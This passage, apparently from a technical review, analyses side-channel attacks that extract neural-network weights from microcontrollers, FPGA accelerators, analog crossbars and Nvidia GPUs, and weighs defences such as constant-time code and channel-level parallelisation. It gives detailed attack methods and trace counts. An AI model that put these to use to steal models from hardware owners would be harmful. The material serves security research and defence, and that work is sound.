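| Output | 00000011 | 00000000 |

Both cases take the same time, but the mask contains eight ones in the first and none in the second. With 32-bit numbers, the difference is 32 ones. Maji and colleagues had noticed this weakness themselves. With more than 25 measurements, a statistical test could distinguish the power traces of positive and negative inputs.

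Coqueret and colleagues recorded 10,000 electromagnetic traces and used k-means clustering to sort them into two groups. They then assigned each new trace to the group whose average it resembled more. On 12 neurons, this correctly identified whether the neuron was active from a single trace in 85.9% of cases. As in the timing attack, a trigger marked the ReLU, though the researchers say the ReLU's pattern was easy to distinguish from the preceding multiplications.

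The grouping provides what cryptographers call an oracle, a source that answers one type of question. Here the question is whether two observations show the same activation state. The attacker picks a neuron, finds two inputs that put it in different states and bisects between them to find the point where it switches. Because the trace shows which neuron switched, the attacker does not have to sort the points by neuron afterwards. In the divide-and-conquer part of the method, the attacker can treat each layer as a separate network and calculate its inputs from the layers already copied.

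The clustering doesn't reveal which group is active. But all neurons use the same ReLU code, so the groups have the same meaning for all of them. Comparing a layer's neurons on one input leaves two possibilities instead of 2^m. Either the first group is active for every neuron, or the second is. The attacker assumes one and continues. If the assumption is wrong, the copied layer's outputs are wrong, and no weights in the next layer fit that layer's switching points well. On the board, a single trace was enough to assign the correct relative sign to 99.7% of neurons.

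Some neurons hardly ever switch between active and inactive. The copy can leave out those that are always inactive. If a neuron is always active, ReLU has no effect on it, so its weighted sum passes unchanged into the next layer. The attacker can then recover its weights from that layer's equations. Coqueret and colleagues also describe neurons that switch normally but have an input that is nearly always zero. The weight on that input disappears from most equations, and recovering it can take ten times as many queries.

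### How good the copies were

The last layer has no ReLU and therefore no switching points, so Coqueret and colleagues trained it on the labels from the queries they had already made. The results of the complete extractions are below. Agreement is the share of inputs for which the copy and the original chose the same label. The last network listed is a shortened MobileNet, a compact convolutional image classifier.

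| Network | Number format | Queries | Largest error in hidden layers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024-2-2-1 | 64-bit | 142,000 | 2^−42.5 | 99.5% |
| 3072-256-256-256-64-10 | 64-bit | 77 million | 2^−26.6 | 97.2% |
| 3072-512-256-64-10 | 32-bit | 67 million | 2^2.3 | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNet | 32-bit | 400,000 | 2^−4.3 | 88.4% |

All four extractions are simulations that assume an error-free oracle. Only the detection of activation states was tested on the board. The third network's 1.7 million weights would take up 6.9 MB, and the board has 2 MB of flash memory, so the network could hardly have run there without external memory. The copy of this network is functional but far from exact, since at least one of its hidden weights was wrong by almost 5.

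The last layer caused most of the disagreement. When the researchers gave the MobileNet copy the original's last layer, agreement rose to 99.56%. A new network trained on the same random queries and labels agreed with the original on only 21.1% of test images. One common method was used to produce adversarial inputs on the copies of the last three networks, and more than 97% of those inputs also fooled the originals.

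Coqueret and colleagues also simulated their attack on the six small networks from the comparison between the black-box and scan-chain attacks. In these simulations, the attacker could also see the exact final output, which made the last layer easier to recover. The attack recovered the weights more precisely than the 2020 black-box attack for all six networks and needed fewer queries for four. For 10-20-20-1, it took about 50,000 queries instead of 140,000. It needed more queries for the two networks with a single hidden layer, for example 1.6 million instead of 600,000 for 784-32-1. The scan-chain attack had needed about 15,300 for that network, so learning only whether a neuron was active, instead of its whole output, increased the number of queries about a hundredfold.

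Unlike earlier label-only attacks, the method can handle pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values into one. When a layer keeps only the largest value, a neuron can switch between active and inactive without visibly affecting the label boundary, but a probe next to the chip can still detect the switch. Black-box attacks have since removed part of this advantage. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports an attack on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with pooling layers.

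### What oracle errors cost

A bisection needs about 40 oracle calls, and one wrong answer makes it end at the wrong point. At 85.9% accuracy, only 0.2% of searches would find a true switching point. The attacker can improve accuracy by repeating each query and taking the majority answer. Coqueret and colleagues calculate that seven traces per query raise the accuracy above 99% and 13 raise it to 99.9%, at which 96.1% of searches would succeed.

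This is still not enough for a large network. In the 3072-512-256-64-10 network, a first-layer neuron needs 3,072 switching points, and about 120 of them would be wrong. Least squares uses every equation, so these errors would distort all the weights. Coqueret and colleagues suggest solving random subsets of the equations and looking for a consistent answer. They didn't test this, and it seems unsuitable here because a subset with 3,072 equations would almost never be free of errors.

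More repetition should work better. If the errors in repeated traces are independent, taking the majority result of 31 traces would leave roughly one wrong point for every nine neurons. The attack on this network would then take about two billion traces, or eight months at a hundred traces per second. The shortened MobileNet would take about a day and a half at the same rate. But the errors may not be independent. If the particular number the chip is processing causes an error, the error will recur in every repetition.

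### The price of hiding the bit

In one accelerator design, skipping zero-valued inputs made a set of image classifiers 37% faster on average, with improvements between 24% and 55%. However, irregular memory accesses can make skipping zeros slower than multiplying by them.

In a fully connected layer, skipping the weights of zero inputs saves much more data than compressing the outputs, but it can also reveal more. Take a layer with 2,048 inputs, 2,048 neurons and 8-bit values, in which half of the inputs and half of the outputs are zero. Compression reduces the outputs from 2,048 bytes to 1,280, including the map of which outputs are zero. This saving is negligible next to the 4.2 MB of weights, so a designer could leave the outputs uncompressed with almost no loss. Skipping the weights of zero inputs saves 2.1 MB. But if the chip fetches the weights from external memory, the addresses show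 which inputs it skipped, and therefore which neurons in the previous layer were active. Encrypting the weights doesn't hide this.

Constant-time code is easier to justify. Maji and colleagues found that their constant-time ReLU was slower than the usual version for integers but faster for floating-point numbers, where it avoids a slow comparison. The difference in speed hardly matters in a fully connected layer, where a neuron with 784 inputs performs 784 multiplications and only one ReLU.

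Making the multiplications constant-time adds more overhead. The researchers did this by storing all the weights of a layer as integers with a common scale. This reduced the storage for each weight from four bytes to three, but a multiplication took about twice as long on the ATmega328P. The total time for a neuron increased by less because additions became simpler. These changes remove the timing differences, but the researchers could still use CPA on power traces of the new multiplication to determine a weight's sign and size. Coqueret and colleagues suggest replacing the calculation with a lookup table to hide the ReLU mask as well, but they have not tested this.

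## How parallel hardware mixes the signals of many neurons

An accelerator that gives each neuron its own processing element updates many partial sums in the same clock cycle. Anyone who measures the chip's supply current gets the total of these updates, so the neurons not under attack act as noise. For example, with the input (2, 2), neuron A's 8-bit register goes from 0 to 6 and then to 2, which flips two bits and then one. Neuron B's register flips seven bits and then five at the same steps. The measured signal is proportional to 9 and then 6, and the observer doesn't know how much of it came from A.

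If the neurons' signals were unrelated, the observer could compensate for the mixing by collecting more traces. With n elements whose signals vary equally, the SNR for any one of them is 1/(n − 1), and the correct candidate's correlation is 1/√n. This correlation is 0.25 for 16 elements and 0.06 for 256, so 256 elements would require about 16 times as many traces as 16 elements.

In a fully connected layer, however, all neurons receive the same inputs, so their signals are related. Suppose one element multiplies an input x by 3 and another multiplies it by 5, both starting from an empty register, and the observer tries every x from 1 to 15. Even without measurement noise, their combined signal has a correlation of 0.70 with the prediction for weight 3, 0.73 with the one for weight 5, and 0.74 with the one for weight 1, which neither element holds. The number of ones in the binary form of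 x is moderately related to the number in both 3x and 5x, so both elements raise the correlation for weight 1. If the second element received unrelated inputs, that correlation would be 0.37, compared with 0.69 for weight 3. More traces can't correct this error, because the shared input causes it.

### What each design stores

On FPGAs, registers affect power consumption much more than the logic between them does, according to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021). The observer's predictions therefore depend mainly on which values a design stores and which values they overwrite, both of which are determined by the design's dataflow.

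In the simple design with one element per neuron, the observer predicts how many bits flip when the neuron adds one more product to the sum in its register.

A systolic array is a grid of elements that pass values to their neighbours at every clock tick. In the TPU's version, each element keeps its weight, and the partial sum moves from element to element, gaining one product at each. Each element's register therefore holds the partial sum at the same stage for one input vector after another. If neuron A's first weight is 3 and its first input changes from 2 to 3, the value in the first element's register changes from 6 to 9, which flips four bits. With a weight of 6, the value would change from 12 to 18, which also flips four bits, so this design has the same ambiguity between weights of 3 and 6 as the simple one.

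An adder tree adds many products in a single pass, and only their total reaches a register. No stored value depends on just one or two weights unless the observer can set the other inputs to zero.

| Design | Value in the register | Value that replaces it | Candidates for 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary partial sum | Neuron's sum so far | Same sum plus one product | 256 for the first weight, or 65,536 for the first two together |
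| Systolic array with stationary weights | Sum up to this element | Same stage of the sum for the next input vector | 256 for the first weight, then 256 for the next weight with each surviving candidate |
| Adder tree | Sum of all products | Sum for the next inputs | Every combination of weights, or 256 if only one input is active |

Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2024) used chosen inputs in this way in *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees*. They attacked a digital compute-in-memory design, which multiplies inputs and weights inside the memory array and sends the products to an adder tree. They switched off all the inputs but one, so only a single 4-bit weight reached the tree. A clustering program then sorted the weights by the power consumption they caused into five groups, one for each possible number of ones in a weight, from zero to four.

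The numbers 7, 11, 13 and 14 all have three ones in binary, so they fell into the same group. To separate them, Mir and colleagues also switched on a weight known to be 1. The tree's output became 8, 12, 14 or 15, which have one, two, three and four ones. They recovered every weight, but only in a noise-free simulation of the circuit's logic gates. They based their circuit on a larger design with 64 adder trees. If all 64 trees receive the same inputs, selecting one input activates a weight in every tree, so the power trace again mixes the signals of 64 neurons.

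### How many neurons are too many

Brosch and colleagues tested how many elements can share an input before CPA fails. They simulated the simple design with random 8-bit weights and inputs. The simulation included only the registers' power consumption and no measurement noise, which is the best case for an attacker. On average over 10,000 simulations, a wrong candidate ranked above the correct one at about 10 parallel elements when the attacker targeted the first product, and at about 15 for later accumulations.

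The correct candidate's correlation did not fall to zero as the number of elements grew. Brosch and colleagues describe it with a fitted curve:

r(n) = a·e^(−bn) + c

For the eighth accumulation, a = 0.482, b = 0.507 and c = 0.393. The curve gives a correlation of 0.40 for eight elements and 0.39 for 15. The correct candidate's correlation therefore persists, and the attack fails in the simulation because wrong candidates correlate more strongly. The curve is unreliable for a single element, where it gives 0.68. A noise-free simulation that uses the same leakage model for the predictions and the power must give exactly 1.

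Brosch and colleagues attribute the lower limit to the width of the register, but the shared input may be enough to explain it. If n signals have the same variance and every pair has the correlation q, the correlation of one signal with the total is

r = √((1 + (n − 1)q) / n)

For unrelated signals, q is 0 and the result is 1/√n, which keeps falling as n grows. For a positive q, the result levels off at √q. A q of about 0.15 would produce the lower limit of 0.39.

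Later accumulations are better targets because the register no longer starts at zero, so candidates such as 3 and 6 predict different numbers of flips. The parallel neurons' partial sums have also had more time to diverge. In the simulation, the strongest correlation between the correct prediction and another element's power was 1 for the first product, fell with later accumulations, and leveled off after about eight.

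An observer who starts with a later accumulation has to guess all the weights up to that point together. Eight 8-bit weights give 2⁶⁴ candidates, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second, although Brosch and colleagues call this number manageable. Starting with the first two weights therefore remains the realistic approach.

They also measured the design on an Artix-7 FPGA on a research board, with 100,000 traces for each number of elements. They ran the chip at only 1 MHz because, at higher speeds, capacitors on the supply line spread the current of one clock cycle into the next. With a single element, they could recover the first two weights together from about 20,000 traces. They could not recover the first weight alone, because the chip loaded the next input at the same moment, which affected the trace more than the register did.

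With eight or more elements, wrong candidates had the highest correlation, even for the eighth accumulation when the observer already knew the target neuron's first seven weights. The advantage that later accumulations had in simulation therefore did not raise the limit on the real chip. Weights from a trained layer gave similar results.

Even with one element, the margin was small. The correct pair of weights had a correlation of about 0.79, and the best wrong pair had one of about 0.77. In the simulation, these values were 1 and about 0.2. Brosch and colleagues attribute the smaller measured margin to measurement noise and to other circuits on the chip that the simulation left out.

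The paper also expresses the limit as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) so that it can apply to other designs. In the simulation, an attack needed an SNR of at least 0.045 on average and about 0.1 in unfavourable cases. Elsewhere, the paper gives the limit as about 0.02. These figures are at best a rough guide, because the same SNR hinders an attack much less when the noise is unrelated to the target.

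### Arrays that process different inputs

Brosch and colleagues failed with eight elements, but two other groups recovered weights from nine-element arrays on research boards. For *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis* (2021), Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues built two types of 3×3 array on a Spartan-3A FPGA. One was a wavefront array, in which the partial sums stay in place while inputs and weights move through the grid, and the other worked like the TPU. For *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (2021), Li, Tiwari and Orshansky tested a single column of three elements and a 3×3 array, both with stationary weights, on a SAKURA-G board. All the weights were 8-bit integers.

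| Experiment | Elements | Traces from the target | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and colleagues, wavefront array | 9 | 20,000 | 9 of 9 |
| Yoshida and colleagues, TPU-type array | 9 | 50,000 | 6 of 9, with two possibilities for the other 3 |
| Li and colleagues, one column | 3 | 20,000 | 3 of 3 |
| Li and colleagues, 3×3 array | 9 | 460,000 | 3 of 9 |
| Li and colleagues, 3×3 array, with a practice device | 9 | 40,000 | 9 of 9 |

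Brosch and colleagues attribute Yoshida's success to the way inputs move through the array. Neighbouring elements work on different inputs at any one moment, so their signals are unrelated noise, which the observer can reduce by collecting more traces. The observer also has several chances to find each weight, because in the wavefront array the same weight passes through three elements, each working on a different input vector.

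The attacks still had to deal with the ambiguity of the first product. Yoshida and colleagues used ordinary CPA on one element of the wavefront array and obtained weights of 11, 23 and 36, when the true weights were 22, 46 and 73. Because the first weight came out at half its true value, the later weights came out at about half theirs too.

They solved this with chain CPA, which keeps several candidates for the first weight instead of only the best one. The attack continues separately from each candidate and chooses the sequence with the highest correlation at the last step. With four candidates for the first of three weights, it has to test

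256 + 4 × 256 × 2 = 2,304

predictions, compared with 16.8 million for all combinations. On the wavefront array, chain CPA found the correct weights in all nine elements, where ordinary CPA had succeeded in seven.

On the TPU-type array, one neuron's weights remained ambiguous. The true weights were −92, −20 and −104, but two of the three attempts gave −23, −5 and −26. These are a quarter of the true values, so the partial sums have the same binary digits shifted by two places, as long as they divide evenly. Yoshida and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could try both sets of weights on a second device and compare its outputs with the target's.

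Li and colleagues had more trouble with the first product. In their single column, 100,000 traces were not enough to identify the first weight directly, and the correct value ranked about 50th. They kept the 50 best candidates, extended each through the remaining two elements, and recovered all three weights with 20,000 traces. The correct combination then had a correlation of 0.063, which corresponds to an SNR of about 0.004 by the formula for unrelated noise. This is less than a tenth of the 0.045 that Brosch and colleagues found necessary with shared inputs.

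The 3×3 array behaved differently. Inputs enter on the left and move right, while partial sums move down. After an input changes a partial sum, the input moves to the next column and the sum moves to the row below. In the next cycle, two elements in neighbouring columns update sums that both contain this input. Li and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.29 between the numbers of flipped bits for one such pair, and close to zero for most other pairs.

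As a result, the attack recovered only the three weights in the right-hand column, where the inputs stop moving, from 460,000 traces. A simulation without noise recovered the same three weights, so poor measurements were not the main problem. The other columns' calculations evidently caused the failure, because when Li and colleagues set the weights in two of the three columns to zero, they could recover the weights in the remaining column with at most 30,000 traces. The attack on the full array found none of the nine weights when the leakage model was the Hamming weight instead of the Hamming distance.

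The practice device let them remove one column at a time. They began with the right-hand column, which they could already recover, and loaded its weights into an identical device with all the other weights set to zero. They then gave this device the same inputs as the target, recorded its traces and subtracted them from the target's. The remaining signal came mainly from the other two columns, and they could now attack the middle column, the easier of the two. After subtracting that column's signal as well, they recovered the left-hand column.

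The experiment used 120,000 traces from the practice device and 60,000 from the target, of which 40,000 were enough. Li and colleagues conclude that both kinds of array are ultimately vulnerable. This is convincing for nine elements, but the TPU has 256 columns. Even if 40,000 traces per column were enough, subtracting the columns one by one would require about 10 million practice traces. The current from the other 255 columns would probably also raise the number of traces needed, and small differences between the two devices would add up with each subtraction.

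It is also unclear whether the method would work on the design that Brosch and colleagues studied. In that design, every element receives the input at the same time, so no column is easier to attack than the others. The observer would need another way to recover the first neuron.

In existing accelerators, some elements can share an input while others work on different data. For example, Brosch and colleagues discuss an 8×8 array for recognising spoken keywords, in which eight elements share each input and the other 56 work on different data. They expect this array to be difficult to attack through the supply current, but they did not measure it, and they leave the effect of mixed noise for future work.

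### Measuring only part of the chip

Running neurons in parallel hides their individual signals only if the observer measures them all together. A small electromagnetic probe close to the chip picks up nearby circuits more strongly than distant ones, so it can reduce how many neurons contribute to the trace. Brosch and colleagues calculate that the probe would have to isolate 15 or fewer elements if there were no noise. On their FPGA, it would have to isolate four or fewer.

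This is a demanding requirement for a large array. Suppose the probe picks up the target element g times as strongly as each of the other n − 1 elements, and their signals are unrelated. The SNR is then

SNR = g² / (n − 1)

With 256 elements, g has to be about 9 to match the SNR of a supply measurement of four elements. If the elements share inputs, g has to be larger, because their contributions tend to rise and fall together instead of partly cancelling.

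The attacker also has to know where to put the probe. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, each element occupied its own square region of the FPGA. This layout would help such a probe, but they measured only the total power. An attacker usually doesn't know the layout of a finished product and may have to open the package to get the probe close enough.

Li et al. and Yoshida et al. both expect local measurements to make attacks on larger arrays easier, but neither group tried such measurements. The physical argument is sound, since a probe that isolated one element would let an attacker treat the parallel hardware as sequential. None of these experiments shows how close a real probe can come to isolating one element on a dense accelerator. A design that is safe from measurements on the supply line therefore isn't necessarily safe from its owner, who could also measure locally.

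### Parallelism as a deliberate defence

A designer can order the calculations so that many weights always share an input. *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization* (Zhu, Lin and Zhou, 2025) applies this approach to convolutional layers, which contain several channels, each with its own small set of weights. The original design calculated the products within one set of weights in parallel. The new design takes one input value at a time and multiplies it by weights from many channels at once, much as a fully connected layer multiplies an input by weights from many neurons.

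The experiments tested the first layers of three image classifiers on a PYNQ-Z2 research board, which imitated an FPGA shared by several customers. The success rate is the share of weights that the attack identified correctly, and the rank is the correct weight's average position among the 256 candidates.

| Design | Parallel channels | Success rate | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, all three networks | – | over 96% | below 1.5 |
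| LeNet-5 | 6 | about 24% | above 45 |
| MobileNet | 8, 16 or 32 | below 4.5% | 100 to 130 |
| VGG-16 | 8, 16 or 32 | below 4.5% | 100 to 130 |

Zhu and colleagues report that the average success rate fell from 97.13% to 5.46%, but the defence worked much less well for LeNet-5 than for the two larger networks. Random guessing would succeed in 0.4% of cases and give an average rank of about 128. The attacks on the larger networks were often close to guessing, while the attack on LeNet-5 still revealed a good deal.

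The jump between six and eight channels fits the FPGA measurements by Brosch and colleagues, whose attack also failed with eight or more elements. The boards and networks differ, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that designers should avoid very small groups.

The defence is attractive because it needs no random numbers and only changes the order of the work. Zhu and colleagues say that designers can optimise it for either 83.64% less resource overhead or 83.01% better timing, but they don't specify which design each figure refers to. Many accelerators already use this arrangement for speed in fully connected layers, so the protection adds no overhead there. The tests did not include a practice device or a local probe, which are the most obvious ways to defeat the defence.

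### When products add up as currents

An analog crossbar, the extreme case of parallel hardware, is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device stores a weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The inputs are applied as voltages, and each device passes a current equal to its input voltage times its conductance. The currents for one neuron add up on a shared wire, which forms the whole weighted sum in one step, so an attacker using CPA has no series of partial sums to follow.

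A conductance can't be negative. Designers therefore represent each weight by two devices, with conductances G⁺ and G⁻, and subtract one current from the other. The weight is proportional to G⁺ − G⁻, but the supply has to provide both currents. Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks*, writes the total current as

i_total = Σⱼ vⱼ · Σᵢ (G⁺ᵢⱼ + G⁻ᵢⱼ)

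Here vⱼ is the voltage for input j, and i indexes the neurons. If one conductance in each pair is close to zero, the pair's sum is proportional to the weight's absolute value. The observer can then measure the sum of the absolute weights on one input by applying a voltage to it and setting all the other inputs to zero.

In the example network, the weights on the first input are 3 and −1, and those on the second are −2 and 4. In suitable units, the input (1, 0) gives a current of 3 + 1 = 4, and the input (0, 1) gives 2 + 4 = 6. Other inputs add no information. For example, the current for (2, 2) can be calculated from the first two as 2·4 + 2·6 = 20. If the weights are integers, 16 pairs have absolute values that add up to 4, and 24 pairs have absolute values that add up to 6. The two measurements therefore leave 16 × 24 = 384 possible sets of weights, and repeating them doesn't reduce this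 number.

This calculation assumes that the current through each device is proportional to the voltage, that no current leaks through unintended paths, and that the observer measures after the current has settled. Merkel also assumes that designers keep one conductance in each pair near zero because this uses the least power. If they instead kept G⁺ + G⁻ the same for every weight, the total current would not depend on the weights, but the chip would use more power.

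Merkel simulated single-layer networks for handwritten digits and small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 collection) to test what an attacker could do with these sums. A digit network with 784 inputs and ten neurons has 7,840 weights, but the total current yields only 784 sums. An attacker could still use the sums to identify the pixels with the largest average effect on the network's errors, since the correlations between the sums and these effects were 0.87 to 0.98 on the test images. For individual images, the average correlations were much lower, from 0.26 to 0.70.

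An attacker could use the sums to choose which pixel to change in an adversarial input. In the simulations, changing the pixel with the largest sum reduced accuracy more than changing a random one. Changing several pixels worked less well, because the sums don't show whether to make each one lighter or darker. If the attacker can also read exact outputs from a layer without a nonlinear function, 784 independent queries reveal all the weights, and the current adds no further information. Merkel found that when fewer queries are available, including the current when training a copy of the network could improve attacks based on that copy.

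*Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2022) used simulated power traces to identify the type, order and size of layers without prior knowledge of the network. This does not require separating the currents of individual weights, because the traces change with the structure of the calculation.

*Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to separate the mixed signals of many neurons, assuming that someone has secretly added a small circuit to the chip during design or manufacture. When the attacker sends a particular image, this circuit diverts the current away from all but one of the converters that turn the crossbar's currents into digital numbers. The attacker then activates a single memory device and compares the power trace with a library of known traces. The converters use more than 80% of the chip's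 power, which makes the remaining one easier to observe.

In a simulated network with 400 inputs and layers of 100 and 10 neurons, the attack recovered more than 90% of the weights with the help of an added circuit. This is weak evidence of how well it would work on an unmodified chip. Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues expect the attack to be harder without the circuit, because the attacker would have to assign the signal to particular weights.

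These crossbar attacks were all simulated. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey that covers this type of hardware, still calls for tests on real devices under realistic conditions. Real measurements could be less exact than the equations suggest, because individual memory devices differ and current can leak through unintended paths.

Some proposed protections address a different threat. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) describes two mechanisms meant to protect weights on compromised hardware. One uses a secret key to rearrange data in the crossbar, and the other adds columns that help prove ownership if someone copies the weights. Rearrangement alone would not hide the sums that Merkel's method measures, because moving an input's weights to different places does not change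 their total conductance.

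## Measurements on GPUs, commercial accelerators and shared FPGAs

Commercial chips run hundreds or thousands of operations in parallel at high clock speeds, and their software is often closed-source. Researchers have nevertheless recovered weights from commercial GPUs, although the attacks described below reached at most two layers of a network. From most other commercial accelerators, they have recovered only the network's structure (the number, types and sizes of its layers).

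### Finding one weight in a GPU

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; presented at USENIX Security 2025) reported the first recovery of weights from a GPU through physical measurements. The targets were two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small commercial computers for running networks inside other products. The Jetson Nano's GPU has 128 cores and ran at 920 MHz, while the Jetson Orin Nano's has 1,024 cores and ran at 625 MHz. Both boards ran EfficientNet, an image classifier, using TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks. The attacker knows the network's structure, has an identical board to practise on, and can open the device to hold an electromagnetic probe near the chip.

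A GPU can't add up all of a neuron's products in one step, so it has to store partial sums. The number of weights each stored sum depends on is set by the instructions TensorRT uses. Horvath and colleagues disassembled the compiled program to find this number.

On the Jetson Nano, the weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers. One instruction does two multiply-and-adds in parallel and writes each result to its own half of a 32-bit register. Each partial sum therefore gains one product at a time, so the attacker can guess the weights one by one. Limiting the search to weights between −5 and 5 leaves 35,330 candidates for each.

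On the Orin Nano, with 8-bit integer weights, a single instruction multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds the products to the partial sum. Only the new total reaches the register, so the attacker has to guess all four weights together, which gives 2³² (about 4.3 billion) candidates. An attacker who can choose the inputs can set three of them to zero, so that only one weight affects the result and there are 256 candidates. For example, with the weights (3, −2, −1, 4) and the inputs (2, 0, 0, 0), the partial sum rises by 3·2 = 6.

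The attacker also has to find the moment at which a particular weight affects the signal, and a trace of the first layer on the Jetson Nano contains 400,000 measurements. Horvath and colleagues located these moments on the practice board. They recorded one set of traces with a fixed weight and another in which that weight took a new random value for each trace, and kept everything else the same. For every moment, they then calculated Welch's t:

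t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average signals in the two sets, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. If the weight has no effect on the signal at that moment, t is usually close to 0. An absolute value above 4.5 marks a moment whose signal is worth using in the attack. About 30,000 traces were enough to locate the first weight.

The test finds the moment in a trace when a weight matters but doesn't reveal the weight's value, so the attacker then applies CPA to traces from the target. GPUs don't always run their threads (parallel strands of a program) in exactly the same order, which shifts that moment slightly between runs, so the attacker has to align the traces around it before calculating any correlations.

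### How much of the network the attack recovered

The results for the two boards were:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers recovered | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to calculate one weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

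On the Orin Nano, the attack needed an average of 300,000 traces when the GPU processed one input at a time and 500,000 when it processed 16 together. The larger batch uses 14 times as many threads, but the GPU can run only a limited number at once, so most of the extra threads lengthen the computation instead of adding noise.

EfficientNet has millions of parameters, so even the larger total is less than 1% of the network. At six minutes each, calculating 9,564 parameters would take about 40 days on one GPU, and a million would take more than 11 years. The work is easy to split among many GPUs, and Horvath and colleagues think that a well-funded company or state could extract a full model. However, they give detailed results for only a few individual weights and refer to extracting a kernel (one small set of convolutional weights) from the first two layers, so the larger totals are hard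 to check.

The networks also had random weights instead of trained ones. Random weights are enough to show that the hardware leaks, but trained weights may be harder to recover because they are often small, and rounding can hide a small product in a large partial sum, just as it can hide a bias. As in other CPA attacks on partial sums, recovering each weight after the first also depends on correct earlier guesses.

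In another test on the Orin Nano, Horvath and colleagues attacked a fully connected layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons. Again, about 300,000 traces were enough on average if the attacker set three of every four inputs to zero. All 512 neurons receive the same inputs, so the attacker can use the same traces for all of them. About 1.2 million traces should therefore cover the whole layer, in four sets that each leave a different input in every group of four active. Recording them would take days, but calculating all 401,408 weights at five minutes each would take almost four years on one GPU.

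This success seems to conflict with the FPGA measurements by Brosch and colleagues, in which CPA failed when eight neurons shared an input. One possible explanation is that the GPU processes the 512 neurons in groups at slightly different times, so fewer of them contribute to any one measurement. Horvath and colleagues did not investigate this, and for this layer they plotted results for only one weight of the first neuron.

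Deeper layers with 8-bit weights are harder to attack because the attacker can't set their inputs directly. ReLU helps by turning many of those inputs into zeros. If each input were zero half the time, independently of the others, one trace in eight would have the required three zeros, so the attacker would have to record 2.4 million traces to obtain 300,000 useful ones. Horvath and colleagues suggest keeping only the traces with these zeros but did not test it. They also could not recover the biases in this format, because TensorRT stores them as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which leaves 2³² candidates for each.

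### Combining the signals of one weight

*Kraken*, an attack by some of the same researchers, targets the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores. These circuits multiply small tables of numbers in one instruction, and large networks on recent GPUs rely heavily on them. In the convolutional network that the attack targeted, the same weight meets 16 different inputs at once. *Kraken* predicts the combined signal of all 16 results:

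P = Σᵢ HD(sᵢ, sᵢ′), for i = 1 to 16

HD is the Hamming distance, sᵢ is the old content of a register, and sᵢ′ is the result that replaces it. If 16 parallel neurons produce unrelated, equally strong signals, a correct prediction of just one would have a correlation of 0.25 with the total. A correct prediction of the total would have a correlation of 1, before noise from the rest of the chip. Parallel operations can therefore help the attacker when they share a weight, but parallel neurons with different weights make each other's signals harder to detect.

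The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer convolutional network. It used chosen inputs because each result in a register would otherwise have depended on four weights. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, and compares this with "millions" for BarraCUDA. But BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights was 300,000, so the improvement is between none and threefold. Matching BarraCUDA's figure would still be an achievement, because the chip ran at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz and the Tensor Cores do more work in parallel.

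A larger gain came from combining measurements taken at different times. When two instructions use the same weight on different inputs, the attacker can add the two predictions and form a new measurement from the signals at the two moments:

t_c = (t_x + t_y)²

Cryptographers call this a higher-order attack and normally use it against masking, which splits a secret value into random shares. Here it reduces the number of traces needed. With three results combined, the correct candidate for one weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces. *Kraken* notes that placing the probe well still matters most.

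A fully connected layer uses each weight only once when it processes a single input, so it lacks this repetition. When the hardware processes a batch of inputs, it uses each weight once per input. Language models also reuse their weights, because they multiply the same weight matrices by the numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word) in the text.

### Measurements from a metre away

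*Kraken* also tests whether weights can be detected with an antenna instead of a probe beside the chip. The target was an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. In the hardest test, the antenna was 100 cm from the chip, with a pane of glass between them.

The Tensor Core instruction adds eight products before it writes a result to a register. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights, and tested 5,106 candidates for the eighth. They recorded two million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and tried the attack on one weight in each of three tables. The correct candidate ranked first in one table, below four wrong candidates in another, and below eleven in the third.

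These ranks are far better than chance, so the signal depends on the weights. But the attacker recovers only one weight in three, even when given the seven before it, which is far from enough to steal a language model. Without the known weights, *Kraken* estimates up to 2⁴⁴ candidates for each weight, and this assumes the attacker can hold the sum of the other seven products constant. An attacker can't do this with a language model, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication. The paper describes exploiting the far-field signal as not yet practical.

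An attacker might not need to recover every weight. Many developers adapt a published model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small number of additional weights. An attacker who has the published model would only have to recover those. This reduces the calculation considerably, but the attacker would still have to recover each weight without knowing the neighbouring weights.

The antenna easily revealed coarser information. Each generated token produced a visible block of activity in the trace, so an observer could count the tokens. Larger batches took longer to process, though not in proportion to their size.

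### An encrypted accelerator and a simulated attack

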